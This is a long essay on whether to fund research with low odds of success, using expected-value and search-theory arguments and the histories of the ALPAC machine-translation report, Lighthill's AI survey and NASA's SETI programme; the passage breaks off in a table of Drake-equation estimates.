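# Funding research that will probably fail: cost-benefit arguments, past cases and AI safety budgets

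## The case for cutting research that will probably fail

In July 1981 Senator William Proxmire asked the United States Senate to stop NASA from funding a search for radio signals from alien civilisations. He called the project "almost guaranteed to fail" in a speech that Cosmic Search's *Letters* (1982) reprinted.

The low-odds argument is the claim that a funder should cut or refuse a research programme because it is unlikely to succeed. Governments, charities and companies judge programmes' chances all the time, because they have more proposals than money and many of the proposals aim at things nobody yet knows how to do. Critics have used the argument against machine translation, early artificial intelligence and gravitational-wave detectors, and more recently against AI safety research, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of the programmes they doubted later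 succeeded and some never did.

### The argument in full

Laid out in premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. The programme has a low chance of success, meaning a low probability of reaching its stated goal with a stated budget in a stated period.
2. Its payoff, which is what success would be worth in money, lives or knowledge, is limited.
3. The money would do more good somewhere else.
4. So the funder should cut the programme.

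The case for cutting depends almost entirely on the claim that the money would do more good elsewhere. If that is true, a funder who wants to do the most good should move the money, whatever the research's odds of success. Poor odds and a limited payoff are only partial evidence for the claim, because they don't show the value of the best other use, which economists call the opportunity cost. Proxmire argued about cost and usefulness as well as odds, but a shorter version of the argument concludes that research should be cut simply because it will probably fail. That version doesn't work because it leaves out the comparison with other uses of the money.

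The usual way to combine the odds and the payoff is to calculate an expected value, by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a programme costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of producing something worth $220 million, and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected benefit is $11 million, $1 million more than it costs, even though it will fail nineteen times in twenty. The break-even chance of success, at which expected benefit equals cost, is the cost divided by the payoff, or about 4.5% here. If success were worth only $15 million, the break-even chance would be 67%, so a funder who backed many such programmes, each with a 60% chance of success, would lose money despite seeing most of them succeed.

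A large potential payoff does not by itself justify funding a project. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars has an expected value of $1,000, which is less than the cost of writing the proposal. Future payoffs are also easy to exaggerate. When the stakes are as large as human extinction, even a tiny probability can dominate the expected-value calculation, and philosophers disagree about whether to trust the calculation in such cases.

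Funders are usually deciding whether to add or cut the next million dollars, not whether to fund a whole programme. The first few million may pay for the one experiment worth doing, and the next fifty million for repeating it. In that case, the proposed increase is a bad use of money even though the programme is worth funding.

### What the odds are odds of

People who quote a chance of success often conflate three probabilities: that the problem is real, that the research solves it, and that somebody uses the solution. Suppose a government is considering a vaccine programme against a virus that might start a pandemic. It estimates a 20% chance of the pandemic, a 30% chance that the programme produces a working vaccine, and a 50% chance that enough people take it in time. Multiplied together, these give the programme a 3% chance of preventing the harm, so a critic who cites 3% and a virologist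 who cites 30% may be relying on the same estimates.

Multiplying the figures is only correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The figure for uptake, for example, should be for uptake during a pandemic when clinics have a working vaccine, which is probably higher than usual vaccine uptake. Multiplying low estimates without this adjustment gives a result that is too low.

The case for a cut also depends on which estimate is low. If the virus will probably never spread, the expected payoff shrinks and a cut may well be right. If the vaccine design looks poor, the money might be better spent on a different design. If uptake is low, a funder might fix it by spending more on clinics and distribution. Proxmire doubted that aliens exist, that a signal would reach Earth and that it would contain anything useful, so evidence against one of those doubts would not have answered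 the others.

The chance that research solves its problem also depends on its funding. A team with $10 million might have a 5% chance, and the same team with $2 million almost none, because it can no longer buy the instrument that the experiment needs. If a funder forecasts failure and cuts the budget to $2 million, the team's failure doesn't show that the forecast was right, because the cut made failure almost certain. A fair test would need a fully funded programme. Cuts can also keep the odds low even if the money comes back, because staff may leave and students may avoid a field that a prominent funder has called hopeless.

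Advocates can also abuse this point, because they can excuse any failure by saying that the research would have worked with more money. Anyone who makes this claim should have stated beforehand how much money would be enough, and that larger sum then counts as the cost in the calculation.

### Peirce and Nelson

In 1879, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated the choice between research projects as an economic problem in his "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research". Wible (1994) suggests in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* that one could call the note the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

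Peirce measured the state of knowledge by its probable error, the margin of uncertainty around a result. He took the value of a small reduction in that error, divided it by the cost of achieving the reduction, and called the ratio the economic urgency of the study. A funder with a fixed sum should start with the most urgent study and continue until its urgency drops to that of the next, then carry on both together, then bring in another, until the money runs out. If *y* is the urgency of each study and *x* the amount spent on it, the solution for a total budget *C* is the set of amounts for which

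*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + … = *C* and *y*₁ = *y*₂ = *y*₃ = …

Urgency falls as a study goes on, because later improvements cost more and add less than early ones. Peirce gave the example of the chemist Wollaston, who made great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea-tray when chemistry was young. Peirce thought a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment could no longer match those discoveries. In a later passage, which the website Textlog reproduces as *Economy of Research* (2004), he goes further, allowing that it may not be worth gathering any information on some subjects.

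Judging research by what the next dollar adds changes the question from whether to fund a programme to how much to give it. A programme with poor prospects may still deserve a small budget, and a promising one may already have too much. But in Peirce's mathematics every extra observation adds some precision, whereas much of the research debated for its low odds of success advances in larger steps. An unfinished detector produces no data, so each extra dollar looks worthless until the one that completes it. In such cases, the funder has to judge the whole step rather than the next dollar.

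Peirce also came to believe that new money should go mainly into opening up new fields, where returns would probably be higher and last longer, while existing work should continue for as long as it had its trained people and instruments. Continuing existing work can be justified by the cost still to come, regardless of the money already spent. That cost is smaller once a laboratory exists, so the break-even chance of success is lower than it was at the start. A programme can therefore be worth continuing at odds that would not justify starting it.

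In his 1959 paper "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research", the economist Richard Nelson asked how much a society should spend on basic research, which seeks knowledge rather than a particular product, and why private firms spend too little on it. A firm captures only part of what its discoveries are worth, often has to wait many years, and dislikes risks that it cannot spread over many projects. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) calls the first problem a spillover. Other firms use the discovery for free, which raises society's return on the research but not the investor's. So if no company will pay for a line of research, that is fairly weak evidence that the research is worth little.

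Nelson also thought it rational for basic research to have loose goals. His example was Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of chicken cholera, from which they fell ill and recovered. Not wanting to waste the birds, Pasteur later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them. They stayed healthy, and he dropped what he was doing to find out why. Anyone who counts only reaching the stated goal as success will miss payoffs like this and undervalue the programme.

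The chance of an unplanned discovery is probably a weaker argument for sparing a particular programme than its defenders would like, because the rival programme that would receive the money may also make unplanned discoveries. They are a reason to fund basic research as a whole, but they favour one programme over others only if there is some reason to expect more of them from that programme.

Nelson later came to doubt that well-behaved probabilities could describe this kind of research. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) says that his own early work, and that of the economist Kenneth Arrow, did not fully grasp the problem. He distinguishes ordinary risk, where people know the odds, from Knightian uncertainty, where they cannot put odds on the outcomes. In many of the cases that he and his colleagues studied, the people involved had not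 even imagined the path that development took. At Bell Laboratories, William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and Shockley's effort to explain it led to new theory and a Nobel Prize.

If Nelson is right, nobody knew enough to call the research "almost guaranteed to fail" or to give it "a 5% chance". But a defender who gives up on probabilities loses the expected-value argument for the research as well as the objection to it. The defender can still use Nelson's picture of technical progress as a contest between many competing efforts, with the winners known only afterwards. That is a reason to back several approaches, but it gives little help in deciding how much to spend on each.

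### Paying for a first look

Under staged funding, a funder pays for research in steps and decides after each one whether to continue or stop. This weakens the low-odds argument considerably, because the funder does not have to decide about a whole programme at once.

A $100 million programme with a 5% chance of a $1 billion payoff has an expected benefit of $50 million, half its cost, so a funder who must commit to all of it or none should reject it. Suppose, though, that the first $2 million pays for a study with a 10% chance of a promising result. The programme has a 50% chance of success after a promising result and none after a poor one, so its overall chance of success is still 5%. But the funder can stop after a poor result, and so spends the remaining $98 million only one time in ten. This lowers the expected cost to $11.8 million while the expected benefit stays at $50 million, which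 makes the study worth funding even though committing to the whole programme at the start is not.

Weitzman, Newey and Rabin's *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels* gives a general rule for a project with two stages. *R* is the expected payoff, *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the costs of the stages, and *σ* is the amount by which the first stage will move the estimate of the payoff, up or down with equal probability. A funder who must commit to both stages at the start should go ahead only if *R* is greater than *K*₁ + *K*₂. A funder who can stop after bad news should go ahead if *R* + *σ* is greater than 2*K*₁ + *K*₂. When the first stage is cheap and informative, the second condition is much easier to meet. Half the time the funder will stop after the first stage and lose *K*₁, but this money isn't wasted, because the chance to stop made the project worth starting.

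Weitzman and his co-authors used a fuller model to assess whether the US government should subsidise making liquid fuel from coal. Cost estimates in 1980 ran from $24 to $80 a barrel. In their base case, with $10 billion of subsidy needed to finish the programme, the government should keep paying as long as it expected the fuel to cost no more than $11 a barrel above imported oil. It should continue even if it expected a loss within that limit, because it would build the industry only if costs turned out to be low.

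The theory behind that figure comes from Roberts and Weitzman's *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1981). They compare research to oil exploration, where a seismic test can be worth buying even for a field that looks unprofitable on average, because the company will drill only if the result is good. In a special case of their rule, continuing is worthwhile even when the average forecast of the payoff is zero, as long as the standard deviation of the payoff (the usual measure of its spread) is more than about 1.25 times the expected cost of finishing. For this result, they assume that the payoff follows a normal distribution, that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, and that the funder reviews the project continuously.

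Real programmes can break those assumptions in ways that strengthen the case for cutting. Some produce no informative results until the last stage, so the funder can't run an inexpensive early test. The saving also depends on the funder actually stopping. If the $2 million study gives ambiguous results and the programme already has staff, a building and supporters in the legislature, the funder is less likely to stop, and the expected cost rises back towards $100 million.

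### When the long shot should go first

Staging concerns one programme at a time, but a funder often faces several programmes that aim at the same end. Weitzman (1979) proved in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* that, contrary to instinct, it can be better to try a long shot before the programme most likely to succeed.

Weitzman imagined a searcher, Pandora, facing a row of closed boxes. Each holds an unknown reward and costs something to open, and she keeps only the best reward she finds. He gave every box a reservation price, *z*, which is the reward she would need to have found already to be indifferent between stopping and opening that box. The best policy is to open the box with the highest *z* first and to stop once the best reward found exceeds the *z* of every box still closed.

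For a project that costs *c* and yields *V* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, the formula is short. With *z* already in hand, success improves matters by *V* − *z*, so the project is just worth trying when *p*(*V* − *z*) = *c*. Rearranging,

*z* = *V* − *c*/*p*.

The same quantity equals the project's net expected value divided by its chance of success, so if two projects have equal and positive net expected value, the one less likely to succeed should go first.

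Here are two rival methods for doing the same job, of which the funder will use only the better.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of success | 5% | 90% |
| Payoff | $220 million | $15 million |
| Net expected value | $1 million | $3.5 million |
| Reservation price *z* | $20 million | $3.9 million |

B looks better on almost any ordinary test. Suppose, though, that the funder tries A first. One time in twenty A succeeds and the search ends. Otherwise the funder goes on to B, which is worth 3.5. In millions of dollars, the plan is worth

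−10 + 0.05 × 220 + 0.95 × 3.5 = 4.325.

Now suppose the funder tries B first. If B succeeds there is 15 in hand, which is less than A's reservation price of 20, so A is still worth trying, and the position is worth −10 + 0.05 × 220 + 0.95 × 15 = 15.25. If B fails, A is worth 1. The plan as a whole is worth

−10 + 0.9 × 15.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.825.

The gap of half a million dollars arises because a funder who starts with B always ends up paying for both methods. One who starts with A skips B's $10 million in the one case in twenty where A works, which saves $500,000 on average. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains a similar example in terms of information, since only the result from the riskier of the two boxes changes what the searcher does next.

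The advantage of starting with the risky technology can be small. In Weitzman's example, a safe technology is worth 55.5 if developed alone and a risky one is worth 19.7. Starting with the risky one gives 56.3, and starting with the safe one gives 55.9.

Weitzman's rule also depends on assumptions that many real budget decisions don't meet. The funder must be able to afford both projects. With only $10 million to spend, it should choose B, which is worth 3.5, over A, which is worth 1. The projects must also be substitutes. If A and B did different jobs and the funder could collect both payoffs, the two together would be worth 4.5 in either order, and there would be no advantage in trying the long shot first. A legislature weighing a search for alien signals against housing or medicine is in this position, so the rule doesn't help the case for the search. The rule also doesn't justify a project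 whose expected benefit is below its cost, since *z* is then negative. And if every rival project offers the same payoff, the rule ranks them by chance of success per dollar, which is roughly what someone who accepts the low-odds argument would do anyway.

Weitzman also assumes that the funder tries one project at a time, cannot abandon it midway, does not mind risk and faces no binding deadline. A deadline, much like a limit on the number of boxes, favours safer projects, so an official who needs results before the next election has some reason to prefer B. A cheap, dependable project may also deserve to go first if it pays out while the search continues. The rewards must be independent too, so that failure in one project gives no information about another. Weitzman expected the best policy to become very complicated without that condition, but Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for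 the Best Alternative*, showed that simple reservation prices still give the best order for a large class of ways in which a searcher might learn.

The decision is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. In the worked example, A goes first if its chance of success is 5%. Below about 4.6%, its reservation price falls under B's and the order reverses. Below about 4.5%, A is not worth trying at all unless its payoff is larger than $220 million. Funders probably can't tell a 5% programme from a 4.5% one by reading the proposals.

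## Machine translation and artificial intelligence, 1966 to 1983

Governments rarely estimate odds and payoffs that precisely. When American and British officials had to decide whether to keep funding machine translation and artificial intelligence, they asked outside experts. Both times the experts were discouraging, and funding for both fields fell afterwards.

### ALPAC and the cost of translating Russian

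In April 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation. These agencies had spent about a decade funding research on translating documents by computer, mainly from Russian. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. The other members were a psychologist (John Carroll), two linguists (Eric Hamp and Charles Hockett, who resigned early), an AI researcher (Alan Perlis) and two former machine translation researchers (David Hays and Anthony Oettinger). According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), a thirty-year retrospective on the committee's report, Hays and Oettinger had become disillusioned with the field's progress. The committee had no active machine translation researchers among its members, though it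 heard evidence from some.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as going by algorithm from a source text to a useful text in another language, "without recourse to human translation or editing". By that standard, nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of it. The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio was already putting about 100,000 Russian words a day through a computer, but human editors corrected the output, so the committee judged that the system had failed to reach the goal.

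The committee put government spending on the research at $19.8 million, with about $11.9 million from the Defense Department, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is more accurate, because much of the Air Force's share probably paid for computer equipment. Either sum was large for the size of the problem, since the government spent about $13 million a year on all its translation.

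For costs, ALPAC relied mostly on a consultants' study that compared the Air Force system with the Air Force's own staff translators, outside contractors, and the Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government office that sent work to freelance specialists.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | no figure |
| Machine output corrected by editors | $36 | 109 days on average, 44 if urgent |
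| Outside contractors | $33 | about 75 days for a typical document |
| JPRS | $21.60 | 15 days for 50 pages |

The committee's main text gives the JPRS price as $16 per 1,000 English words. A Russian text grows by about 35% in translation, so the price per 1,000 Russian words is the $21.60 in the table. The machine's $36 left out overheads and the cost of the computer, while the contractors' price included their overheads, so the machine's true disadvantage was probably larger. A faster computer would not have reduced the cost much, because over 70% of it was for editing the output and reassembling the document with its figures and equations.

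The evidence that the cheaper human translations were also better is weaker. Seven judges, most of them science editors, ranked five JPRS translations and five from the Air Force, and generally preferred the JPRS ones. But one Air Force translation was a human translator's unedited rough draft, which nearly every judge ranked last, and Carroll tested the difference between the two groups of translations and found that it was not statistically significant.

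Post-editing did not clearly save effort either. The committee asked 23 translators to translate one passage from scratch and correct a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. The four fastest translators lost about a third of their output when they switched to editing, while the four slowest gained a similar proportion.

The committee then asked whether readers could manage with unedited output, which cost only $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words. Carroll asked 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian to rate sentences for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. Three human translations averaged between 7.4 and 8.3, and three machine translations between 4.7 and 5.7. The machine-translated sentences also took about twice as long to read.

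ALPAC turned that extra reading time into money. Let *C*ₕ and *C*ₘ be the costs of human and machine translation, *W* the hourly cost of a reader, *N* the number of readers, and *T*ₕ and *T*ₘ the hours that each reader needs. The saving from using the machine is then

*S* = *C*ₕ − *C*ₘ − *WN*(*T*ₘ − *T*ₕ).

If *C*ₕ is the JPRS price, a reader's time costs $10 an hour and the machine version takes each reader an extra 0.08 hours, machine translation saves $13.97 minus 80 cents per reader for every 1,000 Russian words. The machine is therefore cheaper only when there are 17 readers or fewer. One agency made 175 copies of most of its translations, and with 175 readers the machine version would have cost about $126 more per 1,000 words than a human translation.

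The formula is sound, but its inputs are doubtful. Many of the 175 copies may have gone unread, and the committee itself worried about unread translations. It also cited another test in which readers of raw machine output were only 21% slower, although their comprehension in physics was 29% lower. At that reading speed, the break-even point rises from 17 readers to between 65 and 85.

### No prospect and no need

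ALPAC based its case on both the odds of success and the need. The committee thought it very unlikely that useful machine translation would arrive soon, but did not say that success was impossible. It printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who ran the machine translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Yngve was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be practical, but thought nobody could say when researchers would gain the basic knowledge it required.

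The committee found that the United States had more translators than work for them. JPRS had about 4,000 under contract but used about 300 in an average month. More than 500 were looking for work through the US Employment Service, which had no requests for full-time translators. A scientist could learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less. The committee wrote that its attitude might have been different "if there were some pressing need for machine translation, but we find none".

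The two claims together make a far stronger case than low odds alone. If success had halved the government's $13 million annual translation bill for ten years, it would have saved $65 million. Another $20 million of research would then have needed about a 31% chance of success to break even, ignoring interest. Few people who agreed with the committee about the odds would have put them that high. If success had also halved what private firms spent, the total savings would have been about $110 million and the break-even chance about 18%, which is still higher than "very unlikely" suggests.

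The weak point is the estimate of the payoff, which assumes that people would go on translating about as much as before. If translation were very cheap, they would translate things that nobody would pay a human to translate. ALPAC came close to seeing this. One government programme offered free translations and received five times more requests than it could meet, but the committee refused to count this as a shortage because it held that demand for almost anything free is insatiable. That was a reasonable answer to the question of whether America needed more translators, but a poor reason to value machine translation only by what it would save on existing work, since the researchers were trying to make translation nearly free. Hutchins makes a related criticism, that the committee considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies and overlooked those of commerce and industry.

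He also objects to how the committee illustrated the lack of progress. It printed recent machine translations of a Russian article on space biology and invited readers to compare them with sentences from a 1954 demonstration. The 1954 sentences read much better, which made it look as if machine translation had got worse over ten years. But the builders of the 1954 system had designed it for a small, fixed set of sentences, while the newer programs were translating text that nobody had prepared for them. The committee didn't mention that two of the four newer systems were still prototypes.

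### What happened to the money

ALPAC recommended funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, regardless of its use in practical translation. Pierce estimated that this would cost $2.5 million to $3 million a year at four or five centres, more than the roughly $2 million a year the government had been spending on machine translation. The committee also wanted practical work on making human translation faster and cheaper. One promising aid was a glossary that a computer compiled for each document. In a small West German test, translators without the glossary took 66% longer on average than those who had it.

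Pierce supplied his estimate late, after colleagues feared that officials would take the report as a reason to cut computational linguistics too. They had some reason to worry, since Hutchins says that other scientists and the public heard only that machine translation was hopeless, and that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years.

The same history also shows that the report was not the only cause. The universities of Washington and Michigan had ended their projects in 1962 and Harvard in 1964, and the large project at Georgetown University, which the committee criticised by name, had received no funding after 1963. The committee's figures show that the Air Force cut its annual spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962. Spending jumped to $2 million in 1964 and fell back to $680,000 the next year. Some work continued after 1966, at Wayne State University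 until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The Texas project started again in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens.

Sponsors were already losing patience when they asked for advice, so the ALPAC report probably hastened a decline in funding rather than starting it. Its larger effect may have been to keep funding from recovering, because for years afterwards anyone who proposed machine translation research had to explain why ALPAC was wrong.

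### Lighthill's survey of artificial intelligence

Six years later James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician best known for his work on fluids, reviewed artificial intelligence for Britain's Science Research Council. The council was the main source of money for British university research (McCarthy 1973, reviewing Lighthill's survey in *Artificial Intelligence*). Its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an independent view from outside the field, and Lighthill spent about two months reading and talking to researchers.

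Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered programs meant to replace people at particular tasks, such as recognising speech or working out a molecule's structure from laboratory data. Category C covered computer models of the brain and of human psychology. Category B covered robot building and programs that played games or solved puzzles but were not meant for practical use. Researchers defended this work as a bridge between the other two categories that would give both new ideas.

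Lighthill thought that category A (automation) and category C (research on the brain) had clear aims and some respectable results. He judged the bridge between them a failure. Since only the bridge made artificial intelligence a single subject, he expected the field to split, with automation joining engineering and brain research joining biology and psychology. His survey's argument that success was unlikely therefore applies mostly to general-purpose intelligence, which he thought was as remote as ever.

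Lighthill's main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves problems by search has to consider possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows extremely fast with their length. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and 10 billion of ten. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time. He thought this explained why programs that proved theorems by general logical methods had been disappointing even as computers improved.

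Programs did better when programmers gave them much human knowledge about the problem. The best chess programs played like good club players, using a formula for judging positions that people had worked out from their own experience of the game. Lighthill also admired a program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, that could converse in English about coloured blocks on a table. But it needed a large computer to converse slowly about this tiny world, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending it to a much wider one.

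The argument is strong against blind search, and fairly strong against the idea that programmers could write down everything a general-purpose machine would need to know. It doesn't rule out a machine that acquires the knowledge itself. Lighthill considered learning but dismissed its prospects for the rest of the century. The speech programs that learned from new speakers could handle only very small vocabularies, such as the ten digits, and he suspected that software might never match the brain's ability to organise itself. He had much less evidence for this suspicion than for the limits of the learning programs of 1972.

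Lighthill also used the field's broken promises as evidence. Researchers who had entered it around 1950 or 1960 told him that their hopes were far from fulfilled. Others were still writing to him in 1972 to predict an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000. He conceded that it might be fairer to judge the work by what it had achieved, but thought that such new predictions justified checking the old ones.

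If researchers have missed several deadlines, their next deadline is probably too early as well. Missed deadlines are much weaker evidence about whether the research will ever succeed, because a problem that takes 50 years to solve looks much the same after 25 years as one that nobody will ever solve.

Lighthill's most notorious example of disappointment was machine translation, for which he cited the 1966 American review. His report relied on that review in discussing language, though the two are sometimes remembered as separate verdicts on the same sort of research.

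### The replies

The council published Lighthill's survey in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), along with replies from the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, the computer scientist Roger Needham, and two Edinburgh researchers, Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Donald Michie. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), a history based on Lighthill's and Michie's papers, quotes several of the replies. Needham wrote that he basically agreed with Lighthill. Longuet-Higgins agreed that the main justification for AI was what it could teach people about the human mind, and objected only that Lighthill cared more about the brain's hardware than its software.

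Michie, who led the robotics work at Edinburgh, was the fiercest critic. He complained that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked too hastily and had consulted too few AI experts, especially abroad. The last complaint is hard to reconcile with the survey, which lists about fifty people who had helped, including leading Americans. In a report for the council in the mid-1960s, Michie had himself drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. The picture is so close to Lighthill's categories that Agar, who notes the irony, thinks Lighthill must have taken it from Michie, directly or indirectly.

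American researchers objected too. In May 1973 Nils Nilsson and ten colleagues from Californian institutions and MIT wrote to Flowers about the survey. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, rejected the survey's categories altogether, arguing in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (1990) that they left out almost all of AI's scientific basis. He saw AI as a branch of applied mathematics and computer science that studied how any system, living or not, could achieve goals with the information available to it. He did not think it had to be justified as a service to engineers or biologists.

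If McCarthy was right, Lighthill judged basic research by the standards of applied research. He asked what the bridge work contributed to the fields on either side, although many of the researchers doing it thought they were studying intelligence for its own sake. ALPAC had at least considered whether research could be justified for its own sake, but decided that the agencies were mostly paying for practical results.

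McCarthy also recalls an exchange with Lighthill during their debate at the Royal Institution in London, which the BBC filmed. McCarthy pointed out that physicists had studied turbulence, the irregular swirling of fluids, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, a leading expert on fluids, answered that it was time to give up on turbulence as well. Other researchers carried on and, McCarthy says, made considerable advances. The BBC cut the exchange from the broadcast, so this account depends on McCarthy's memory. If it is accurate, Lighthill's verdict on AI is less informative, because he was also willing to give up on a field that later made progress.

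### Did Lighthill cause the cuts?

Lighthill's survey contains no costed recommendations. He left decisions on projects to the council's boards and committees, and removed his comments on particular British research from the published version. The survey is nevertheless usually said to have brought on an "AI winter", a long period in which money for the field was scarce.

Agar found that the council had given this supposedly independent review a preliminary steer. *Brain boxes* (2025), a Royal Society article that draws on his work, describes the steer as quite strong and links it to worries about cost. Agar also traces Lighthill's conclusions to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. His opinion of block-stacking robots was therefore roughly predictable.

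This weakens the idea that the council simply followed the advice of an impartial expert who had examined the evidence. The survey may still have made a difference, because officials who already doubt a field may hesitate to cut it until an eminent scientist gives them reasons. The steer alone doesn't show what the council would have done if Lighthill had reported enthusiastically.

The effects in Britain were also uneven, even within Edinburgh, the country's most prominent AI centre. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that the reorganisation after his survey had helped AI there to flourish, with the main work "proceeding very satisfactorily while Michie moved to the sidelines". Lighthill was hardly a neutral witness, but his letter suggests that the university kept a substantial AI programme and that Michie lost much of his influence. Lighthill blamed quarrels at Edinburgh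 for the departure of Longuet-Higgins and another senior researcher, and these quarrels had probably made the field easier to attack.

McCarthy blamed the Mansfield Amendment for pushing AI research in the United States towards short projects. Under this law of the early 1970s, the Defense Department could support only research with direct military relevance. McCarthy doubted that Lighthill had done much harm outside Britain.

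Large-scale British funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a government-backed effort in advanced computing that included AI. Japan had announced an ambitious computing project, and British ministers feared falling behind. In October 1982, the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer and Needham, who had endorsed Lighthill's conclusions ten years earlier, had recommended that the council strengthen AI research and significantly upgrade Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

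AI had made some progress in the meantime, but officials' views of what success would be worth seem to have changed more. McCarthy, unimpressed by their reasons, cited Alvey as an example of governments pursuing commercial advantage while ignoring the science. He also argued that some of Japan's goals depended on new ideas that nobody could schedule "with any amount of money".

### How long the forecasts held

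For about a decade ALPAC's forecast was plainly better than those of its opponents. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, responded to the report by wrongly predicting freely usable machine translation within four or five years. The lack of American progress is weak evidence by itself, since the funding cuts would have slowed it, but researchers in Europe and Japan kept working, and in that time their systems still needed human editors for general text. Even Hutchins, who thinks the report did damage, agrees that the translations were poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical.

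The committee made no firm long-term forecast. The belief that machine translation would never work, which proved wrong, came largely from people who took "not soon" to mean "never". The committee itself misjudged the long-term need for translation. It treated translation as a small industry that was already doing its job, and did not ask what people would do with translation that cost almost nothing.

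Lighthill's near-term forecast also did well. He reported that researchers generally thought it unrealistic to expect a general system that could learn and manage a large body of knowledge before the end of the century, and none appeared by then. In 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". The Alvey money and a boom in commercial AI did not quickly change this. *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, part of a later debate about whether Lighthill was right, cites a July 1990 Wall Street Journal report of slow growth and big cutbacks in the American AI industry.

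Lighthill's treatment of the longer term is harder to defend. He considered anything beyond 2000 too uncertain to mention, or to use as a basis for "any present research decisions whatever". Uncertainty about a distant payoff is a reason to give it less weight, but Lighthill gave it none. Under that rule, no council could fund research that needed thirty years, however large the payoff. McCarthy's own estimate in 1990, that human-level AI would take between 5 and 500 years, is too wide to plan a budget around, but it does include the right answer.

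Programs now translate general text without an editor, and general-purpose AI systems converse, write software and prove theorems. Both use very large neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from enormous amounts of data. ALPAC did not consider anything like them. Lighthill discussed neural networks as models of the brain, and learning programs as limited tools for tasks such as recognising spoken digits, but he did not consider what a very large network might learn from enormous amounts of text.

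Steady funding from 1966 or 1973 probably would not have brought this success forward by much. The methods needed fast, cheap computers and vast collections of digital text, and AI budgets had little influence over either. ALPAC had already observed that language research played only a minor part in improving computer hardware, because the computer industry paid for its own development. Much of the extra money would also have gone to the ideas that leading researchers favoured at the time. As late as 1990, McCarthy expected many of the field's basic problems to need advances in mathematical logic, but the successful systems were not built on such advances.

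There is a better case that the cuts did harm. Pierce had argued that small experiments with language had proved deceptive, and that researchers needed large dictionaries and bodies of text to make progress. If the government had funded that work generously for twenty years, people might have found out sooner how much a program could learn from examples. Lighthill saw some value in speculative work on neural networks, as long as it took account of biological evidence. But according to McCarthy, the researchers who later developed these networks based their learning methods on mathematics rather than observations of the brain. Such work did not fit well in any of Lighthill's three categories, and a council that used them to allocate money could easily have overlooked it.

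## The search for extraterrestrial intelligence, 1978 to today

In 1978, NASA asked Congress for $2 million to start looking for radio signals from other civilisations. Hardly anyone had looked before, so there were few results to judge the field by, whereas ALPAC and Lighthill had years of disappointing results to go on. Critics of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) said it would almost certainly find nothing, but neither they nor its supporters could work out the odds.

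### Why nobody could calculate the odds

In a radio search, astronomers look for a kind of signal that no known natural source produces. Stars and gas clouds give off radio noise across a wide range of frequencies, but a transmitter can put all its power into a very narrow range. Astronomers split the incoming radio waves into a huge number of narrow channels and look for one that is much stronger than its neighbours. They then have to rule out satellites, radar and other human transmitters as the source.

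The physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed searching at radio frequencies in 1959, and the astronomer Frank Drake made the first attempt in 1960, observing two nearby stars. NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015) includes John Billingham's history of the agency's search, much of which he led. He explains that engineers favoured a quiet band between 1,420 and 1,665 megahertz. That band alone contains 245 million channels one hertz wide. To detect a signal, a telescope would need to be tuned to the right channel and pointed in the right direction as the signal arrived.

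Drake also wrote an equation for the number of civilisations in the Milky Way whose signals people might detect:

*N* = *R* × *f*p × *n*e × *f*l × *f*i × *f*c × *L*

Astronomers can estimate the first three factors by observation: the number of suitable stars that form each year (*R*), the share of them with planets (*f*p), and the number of habitable planets around each of those (*n*e). Earth is the only known example for the other four: the share of habitable planets where life begins (*f*l), the share of those where intelligence evolves (*f*i), the share of intelligent species that build transmitters (*f*c), and the number of years they go on transmitting (*L*).

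The figures below are invented, but no observation rules out either column.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| New habitable planets a year (*R* × *f*p × *n*e) | 1 | 1 |
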